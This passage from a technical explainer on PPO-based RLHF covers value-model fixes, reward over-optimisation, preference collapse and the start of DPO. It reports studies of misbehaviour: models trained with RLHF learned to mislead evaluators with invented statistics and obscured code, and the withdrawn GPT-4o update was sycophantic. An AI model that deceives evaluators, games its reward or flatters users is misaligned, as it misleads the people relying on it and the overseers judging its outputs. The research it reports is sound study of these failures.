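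This inflated the advantages of earlier tokens more than those of later ones. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the policy's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. They solved this by training the value model on responses from a fixed policy before PPO began updating the policy. Longer pretraining did not always help. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

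The copied value model probably did less harm in the summarisation work because the responses were at most 53 tokens long. In a long solution, the error can affect many more tokens.

Shen and colleagues improved the value model's preparation by using responses from several policies of different strengths. Few of the initial policy's responses are both long and correct, so a value model trained only on them has little basis for judging long solutions. The value model's new output layer also produced much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Standard gradient clipping scales down the whole update when its total size passes a threshold, so these large gradients left the other layers with almost no update. They therefore initialised the output layer with very small weights and raised the threshold from 1 to 10.

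They used the recipe on models with up to 397 billion parameters. The largest averaged 87.3 across five benchmarks with this recipe, compared with 85.1 with a modern version of GRPO. However, they replaced PPO's clipped objective with a related one called CISPO, so the result is evidence for the value model rather than for standard PPO.

#### A reward that fades before it reaches the start

GAE weights the final surprise by $\lambda^{T-t}$ at token $t$. With the traditional setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token of a 53-token summary gets about 7% of it. In a 1,000-token solution, the first token gets less than one part in $10^{22}$. The advantage estimates for early tokens then depend entirely on the value model's predictions. The value model barely learns from the final reward either, because its training targets are built in the same way.

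Yuan and colleagues proposed two separate settings. The value model uses $\lambda = 1$, so its target at every token is the observed reward. The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. With value pretraining and separate settings, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO. The policy still benefited from a $\lambda$ slightly below 1:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
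|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

With a fixed $\lambda$, the share of the final surprise that reaches the first token still shrinks as responses get longer. Many newer recipes therefore set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$, where $T$ is the response length, which keeps that share at about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any length. Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5, which gives about 51%. Qi and colleagues preferred 0.4, which gives about 8%, so the best $\alpha$ seems to depend on the rest of the recipe.

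#### Impossible predictions and inflated advantages

Qi and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time on their small test problem. With rewards of either 0 or 1, the expected reward must lie between 0 and 1, but the value model sometimes predicted numbers far outside this range. Restricting its output to this range made training stable.

This fix does not transfer directly to preference training, because scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no fixed limits and the KL penalty also changes the total reward. A team would have to bound the scores before using it.

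They also recommend dropping advantage normalisation, which many PPO implementations include. It subtracts the batch average from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. As the policy approaches its best performance, the advantages should shrink, and the updates with them. Normalisation prevents this by rescaling even tiny differences to the usual size, so the policy continues to train on what is mostly noise. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. Removing normalisation clearly helped on the small problem set but brought only modest gains on a set of about 40,000 problems, where the policy was still far from its limit.

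Because the team discards the value model after training, the model can use information that the policy lacks. Qi and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each problem. This made its predictions more accurate and improved the policy on the larger problem set. With the smaller set, the policy's performance on new problems peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting.

One of their experiments was closer to preference training, in which a language model scored open-ended responses against a written list of criteria. Bounded predictions and unnormalised advantages again led to faster learning than an existing recipe with a value model. Giving the value model the criteria improved its predictions but not the policy.

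#### Unfinished and noisy responses

Long responses often hit the length limit before they reach an answer. The reward for a response cut off this way is a poor measure of its reasoning so far, so some teams leave these responses out of training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving them out of both the policy's and the value model's training can make the problem much worse.

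If the value model learns only from finished responses, it predicts the average reward among finished responses. PPO then improves that average without directly rewarding the policy for finishing. Suppose unfinished responses earn nothing, and one policy finishes 10% of its responses with a reward of 1 each, while another finishes 90% with an average reward of 0.8. The second policy earns 0.72 per response, compared with 0.10 for the first, but the first has the higher average among finished responses. In one coding experiment that trained the value model this way, the reward for finished responses kept rising while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

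Zhou and colleagues therefore exclude unfinished responses from the policy update but still train the value model on all of them. The summarisation work addresses a similar problem by penalising unfinished responses with a fixed reward of −1.

Rewards also vary much more on some prompts than on others, even when the value model predicts the average well. The expected squared size of a prompt's gradient is proportional to

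$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)$$

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the variance of the reward. If the value model is off by 0.1 on two prompts whose rewards have variances of 0.01 and 1, the totals are 0.02 and 1.01. The noisy prompt then has about 50 times the influence, although the error to correct is the same. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which reduces the difference to about 2 to 1, now in favour of the consistent prompt.

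Their complete recipe stayed stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks. In the coding experiment, none of its three runs collapsed, while two of three did when the team changed only the treatment of unfinished responses. The complete recipe improved on ordinary PPO's best results by 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points on the three tasks, but the larger benefit was probably that training did not collapse afterwards. However, estimating the variance requires several responses to each prompt, whereas a value model can work with a single response, which is one of its attractions.

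#### Predictions that stay flat

A value model can accurately predict the average result for each response and still fail to identify the tokens that decided it. In response B to the sky prompt, the policy's important mistake is writing that blue light has the "longest" wavelength. A good value model's prediction should drop at that word. If the prediction stays at about 0.6 throughout, PPO penalises the whole response, including the correct sentences about sunlight.

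Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested the value model's predictions on mathematics problems. They stopped responses at intermediate points and generated at least 128 continuations from most of these points to estimate the true chance of success. The chance often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the value model's predictions hardly changed.

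Part of the cause is in the loss. With $\lambda = 1$ and a single reward $R$ at the end, every token has the same target. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average prediction over the response, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

The second term on the right grows whenever predictions differ within the response, so it pushes them towards the same value even where the true chance of success changes. Neighbouring tokens also follow nearly identical text, so they produce nearly identical updates.

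Li and colleagues trained the value model on only three points in most responses, at 30%, 60% and 90% of the length, and on a fourth near the end of very long ones. Compared with training on every token, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored 36.6%, so the spacing evidently matters. The gain was small on the larger model, so it is unclear how much the method would help at greater scale.

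This also complicates the earlier advice to set $\lambda = 1$ for the value model. That setting makes the training target unbiased, but identical for every token in a response.

### Signs of a failing run

A PPO run can last for days, so engineers monitor several measurements to catch problems early.

| Measurement | Possible cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model jumps | Updates too large, penalty too weak, or a flaw in the reward model | The responses with the highest scores |
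| Entropy falls close to zero | The policy has settled on one way of answering | Several responses to the same prompt |
| Length climbs towards the limit | The reward model favours length, or the value model ignores unfinished responses | The share of responses that hit the limit |
| Length collapses early on | The value model's predictions are too low near the start | The average advantage at each position |
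| Value loss stays high or swings widely | The value model cannot keep up with the policy, or noisy prompts dominate | The size of the value model's gradients |
| Ratio differs from 1 before the first update | Dropout, or a mismatch between generation and training software | Both sets of log-probabilities |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. If the policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, and at 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.50. Entropy normally falls somewhat during training, because training is meant to make good responses more likely. But if it gets close to zero early on, nearly every sample is the same, and PPO has no better alternatives to reinforce. The original algorithm has an optional bonus for higher entropy to keep the policy exploring, although Schulman and colleagues did not use it in their robotics comparison.

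The value loss needs some care because it cannot normally reach zero. Even a perfect value model cannot predict the random part of the reward. Engineers therefore often monitor explained variance, which compares the remaining error with the variation in the targets:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{G}_t - V(s_t))}{\text{Var}(\hat{G}_t)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means that the value model's predictions account for all the variation, and 0 means that they do no better than a constant. In Zhou and colleagues' stable coding run, explained variance rose steadily and the value model's gradients shrank. In the competing runs, explained variance swung sharply.

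A high explained variance can also be misleading. In one of Qi and colleagues' unstable runs, it quickly approached 1 because the targets contained the value model's old predictions. Measuring it against the observed reward avoids this problem, but a high value can still mislead. For one of the methods that Zhou and colleagues compared, explained variance got close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed, probably because the rewards of a policy that nearly always fails are easy to predict.

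A policy can earn a high reward while writing poor summaries. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and both earned a higher reward than the successful runs, even after the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a divergence of 85 subtracts only 4.25 points, so the total reward still increases if the reward model's score rises by more than that. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these two runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. When the team read the summaries, they found that the policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words.

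## When the policy outruns the reward model

Anyone who read the summaries could see that one policy had left out the spaces between words. Other failures are harder to notice. A policy may give nearly the same answer every time, or write answers that please people without being correct. Much of this behaviour follows from the objective itself, and the policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula.

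### The best possible policy

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities $\pi(y)$ must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the maximum. It adds the term $\lambda(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1)$ to enforce the constraint, then sets the derivative for each response to zero:

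$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Dividing by $\beta$ leaves $r(y)/\beta$ as the only term that depends on the response, and the remaining terms contribute a constant factor. Solving for $\pi(y)$ and writing the prompt back in gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Substituting this back into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Since KL divergence is zero only when two policies match and positive otherwise, no other policy can do better.

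In the sky example, response A scores 1.3 and response B scores 0.2, a gap of 1.1, or about $\ln 3$. If the reference model gives both the same probability, the odds of A over B under the best policy are $e^{1.1/\beta}$, or about $3^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Odds for A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 243 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | about 59,000 to 1 | 0.002% |
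| 0.05 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 0.00000003% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the annotators' three-to-one split. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the annotators' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

The penalty has little effect at these settings because it is small compared with the reward. Always answering A instead of choosing evenly raises the average score from 0.75 to 1.30, a gain of 0.55. It also raises the KL divergence from 0 to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts only 0.07, so always answering A still scores much higher than choosing evenly. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is larger than the gain, and the best policy keeps some of each answer.

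### How a majority becomes the only answer

Like filtering out disputed labels, this sharpening removes legitimate differences of taste or opinion. It does no harm when the minority is mistaken, as in the sky example, but the formula uses only the size of the gap, so it treats both cases alike.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and shows that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the paper's simplest example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. With no KL penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward always gives the first response. A larger penalty coefficient, $\beta$, reduces this effect. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy gives the first response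 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

The effect extends well beyond opinions. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO, which has the same ideal policy as the PPO pipeline, for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and both examples they printed are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. Lost variety can also make a model worse at hard problems. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40% use another, a sharpened policy may try the first method on every attempt, even on problems that only the second can solve.

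Both teams propose changing the penalty. The KL term does two jobs at once: it rewards variety, and it keeps the policy's responses plausible under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary objective. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds in the sky example return to 3 to 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. The team got the best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, because quality fell when $\alpha$ was too high.

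Xiao and colleagues tested a similar entropy term with PPO and measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, but remained substantial.

A real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in that case, training with rewards of 0 or 1 and a small $\beta$ tends towards a policy that repeats a few valid outputs. Such a policy earns nearly full reward, and the small $\beta$ keeps the penalty for lost variety low.

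Raising $\beta$ can preserve variety, but sometimes the model solves far fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on verifiable rewards and compared KL penalties with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the model trained with a $\beta$ of 0.3 kept a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for replay. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so it works well only where the reference model is already good.

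### Rare mistakes and large rewards

When the reward model is wrong about what people prefer, the exponential factor amplifies its mistakes too. At $\beta = 0.1$, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Suppose the reference model writes a certain garbled answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the others. The best policy then gives the garbled answer odds of about 485 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, it would produce that answer only about 7 times in a million.

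The reward model may give some poor answers high scores, but PPO may never find them, because it can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. As training moves the policy towards higher scores, however, responses that were once rare become common, and the preference data contains few examples like them. The reward model's score can then keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

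### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge responses at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair always marked as the better one. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy against each proxy.

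They optimised in two ways: PPO without a KL penalty, and best-of-N selection. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $b$ sets how soon errors offset the improvement. The best-of-N score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the PPO score at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The PPO formula is wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

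Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt (a KL divergence of about 6), then found that its predictions held for up to 60,000 samples (a divergence of about 10).

Larger proxies were more robust. For PPO, $a$ barely changed with the proxy's size, while $b$ fell steadily. Even a small drop in $b$ can raise the peak gold score substantially. For example, with invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. Lowering $b$ to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1, at a divergence of 106.

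More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data brought a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

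PPO reached the same proxy score as best-of-N at a much higher KL divergence from the initial policy, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. For example, a KL of 10 is extreme for best-of-N but modest for PPO.

Gao and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The milder one is random error. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky noise. The share of any gain that is real is

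$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\text{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, half the apparent gain is real on average. This error slows progress but cannot reverse it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true reward to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

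### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall has also appeared in other settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, including when they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The problem can evidently occur without a separate reward model.

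Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

The smaller term limits the gain. Allowing more divergence than $\log M$ brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation, while allowing less leaves some of the data's value unused. Extra data has diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

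Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguishes the two, although the rule had a clearer advantage with larger proxies. Both fit much better than assuming that gains grow linearly with the number of comparisons or with its square root.

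Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights existing samples, but they did not test PPO. A team can therefore use the rule to judge how the KL limit should grow with the dataset, but should not use it to calculate the limit for a particular run.

All these gold-model experiments share a larger limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold model is correct by definition, so the only possible error is the gap between the proxy and the labels, whereas labels from human annotators can themselves be wrong.

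### When the labels reward the wrong thing

The two causes need different tests. If the reward model has failed to capture what annotators prefer, they will dislike the trained policy's responses when shown them, which will reveal the problem. If the annotators themselves reward the wrong thing, they will like the new responses, and only a more careful check will show that quality has not improved.

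Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a check in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Both tasks had reliable answers that the evaluators could not see.

For the questions, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from human judgements of such arguments, and another from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' responses. The team had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded each program for passing its two easiest tests in the dataset.

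Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before PPO | Wrong outputs approved after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
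| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. After training, the question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

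When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than PPO itself. "Misled" does not imply intent here, since training reinforced whatever passed a weak check. The programming result comes from a reward that imitated hurried checking, so it may not hold for a reward model trained on programmers' preferences. The question-answering results are closer to the normal pipeline, though both models were small by current standards.

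### The GPT-4o withdrawal

A commercial example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please or agree with the user. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

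The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish separate tests of each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. User approval had also been part of the training reward, so approval in the trial could not show that rewarding it had been a mistake.

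### How a small bias grows

Even a weak annotator bias toward agreement, the label bias described earlier, can change a policy. Suppose a user asks the model to confirm that blue light has the longest wavelength. The reference model wrongly agrees 20% of the time, and annotators prefer agreement to correction by 57% to 43%, a gap of about 0.3 in reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^3$, or about 20, so the best policy agrees 83% of the time.

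Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general result. If $p$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, the change in that rate under the best policy is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. Sycophancy rises whenever $m_1$ is larger. Because these are averages of exponentials, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can cause a rise even if correcting responses score better on average. The factor $p(1-p)$ also means that a reference model that almost always corrects the user changes little, unless the gap in reward is very large.

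Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, then generated and scored 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake for each prompt. On about 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it started from. The team had instructed a model to agree or disagree, so the 30 to 40% figure may not match what a policy would encounter in its own responses. The results still show that the direction of the effect varies from prompt to prompt, and that preference training often makes a model more willing to correct people.

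This counts against the strongest claims about sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of asking which response is better, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. More labels with the same bias would certainly not help, but different labels might, such as those from annotators who have time to check the facts. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when annotators judge answers to their own prompts, because the annotators share the misconceptions in those prompts. This supports the earlier proposal to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers.

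### What the remedies can reach

Most remedies target errors in the reward model, and only some of them help when the labels are at fault.

| Remedy | Reward model misjudges preferences | Labels reward the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty or early stopping | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Ensemble of reward models | Helps where the models disagree | No help if they share the bias |
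| Length correction | Removes one known error | Removes one known bias |
| Fresh labels on new responses | Corrects errors as they appear | Helps only if the judging improves |
| Penalty for agreeing with false beliefs | Targets sycophancy | Targets sycophancy |

#### Staying close to the reference model

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Different penalties ended training at different points, but at any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without changing the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

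With one reward model and 25% of labels flipped, Coste and colleagues needed a $\beta$ of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation under PPO, and the policy performed significantly worse at that setting.

Early stopping removes the need to choose a penalty, but the team has to know when quality peaks. The proxy score cannot show this because it keeps rising, so the team needs regular human evaluation or a stronger judge that it does not train on. If the evaluators share the annotators' weaknesses, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, their approval will keep rising and the team will continue training. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping early cannot fully fix lost diversity, because training still moves the policy towards the wrong target.

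#### Using several reward models

Reward models trained on the same data often give similar scores to familiar responses but different scores to unfamiliar ones. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical labels, changing only the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

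Suppose five reward models score an odd response 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.4. The mean is 1.8, so one faulty model still makes the response look good. Using the lowest score instead gives 1.0, and subtracting half the variance of 1.7 from the mean gives 0.95.

For best-of-N with a reward model of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, while the two cautious methods did not. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A $\beta$ of 0.01, one-twentieth of what a single reward model required, was enough and caused no notable loss of performance.

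The results are strong, but the labels were flipped at random. If most annotators prefer flattery, all five models will learn to reward it, and their agreement will make the wrong scores look reliable.

#### Correcting for length

A length correction subtracts some of the reward that a response gains by being long. It can remove a length bias that the developer has identified, whether the bias came from the annotators or the reward model. Evidence that it prevents over-optimisation is poor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a correction to DPO-type training changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Presumably, the policy can exploit other features once length no longer raises the reward. The experiment did not use PPO, and the correction might have a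 different effect there.

#### Collecting new labels

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's latest responses. If a team covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

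In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model in place of annotators. Over-optimisation generally fell from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the data collected so far worked much better than using only the latest batch. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the safest choice, since policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

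The new labels in this experiment were always right. Another round of hurried human judgements would instead train the reward model to keep favouring convincing mistakes.

#### Changing what counts as good

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level:

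$$\max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the wavelength example, the penalty is 0.3, equal to the advantage that agreement had gained, so the rate of agreement returns to 20%. The paper does not train a model with this penalty, though it cites earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

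Better labels address the problem more directly. Wen and colleagues got better results by rewarding actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode mainly by changing how it approves models. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. Since such tests detect only the faults someone thought to look for, it also promised to give more weight to the impressions of expert testers, who had noticed something was off.

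## Which parts have been replaced

Researchers have since found ways to remove or replace almost every part of the pipeline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. RLOO and GRPO keep reinforcement learning but drop the value model, and verifiable rewards replace the reward model with a rule or test. The table applies the earlier memory estimate, in which PPO needs 252 GB when each of its models has 7 billion parameters.

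| Method | Source of the reward | Responses sampled in training | Models in memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model | One or more per prompt | Policy, value, reward, reference | 252 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | Reward model | Several per prompt | Policy, reward, reference | 140 GB |
| DPO | The preference pairs | None | Policy, reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty | Rule or test | Several per prompt | Policy | 112 GB |

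### DPO: no reward model and no sampling

The formula for the best policy, derived in the previous section, turns a reward into a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses it in the other direction, to turn a policy into a reward. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

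Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and leaving out the term that cancels gives each response an implied score $u$:

$$u(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

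The DPO loss compares the implied scores of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(u(x, y_c) - u(x, y_r)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio. The policy acts as its own reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint is only implicit, through the reference model's probabilities.

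Suppose that, for the sky prompt, the reference model gives response A a log-probability of −30 and response B a log-probability of −40. Partway through training, the policy gives them −28 and −43. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's implied score is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and B's is $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$. The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a prediction that people choose A 62% of the time, and the loss is 0.47 when the labeller chose A.

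The gradient shows what an update does with that loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1 - p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of the recorded choice, 0.62 in the example. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with less effect on pairs that the policy already gets right. The code is similar to that for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no generation, value model or clipping.

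#### What fixed pairs leave out

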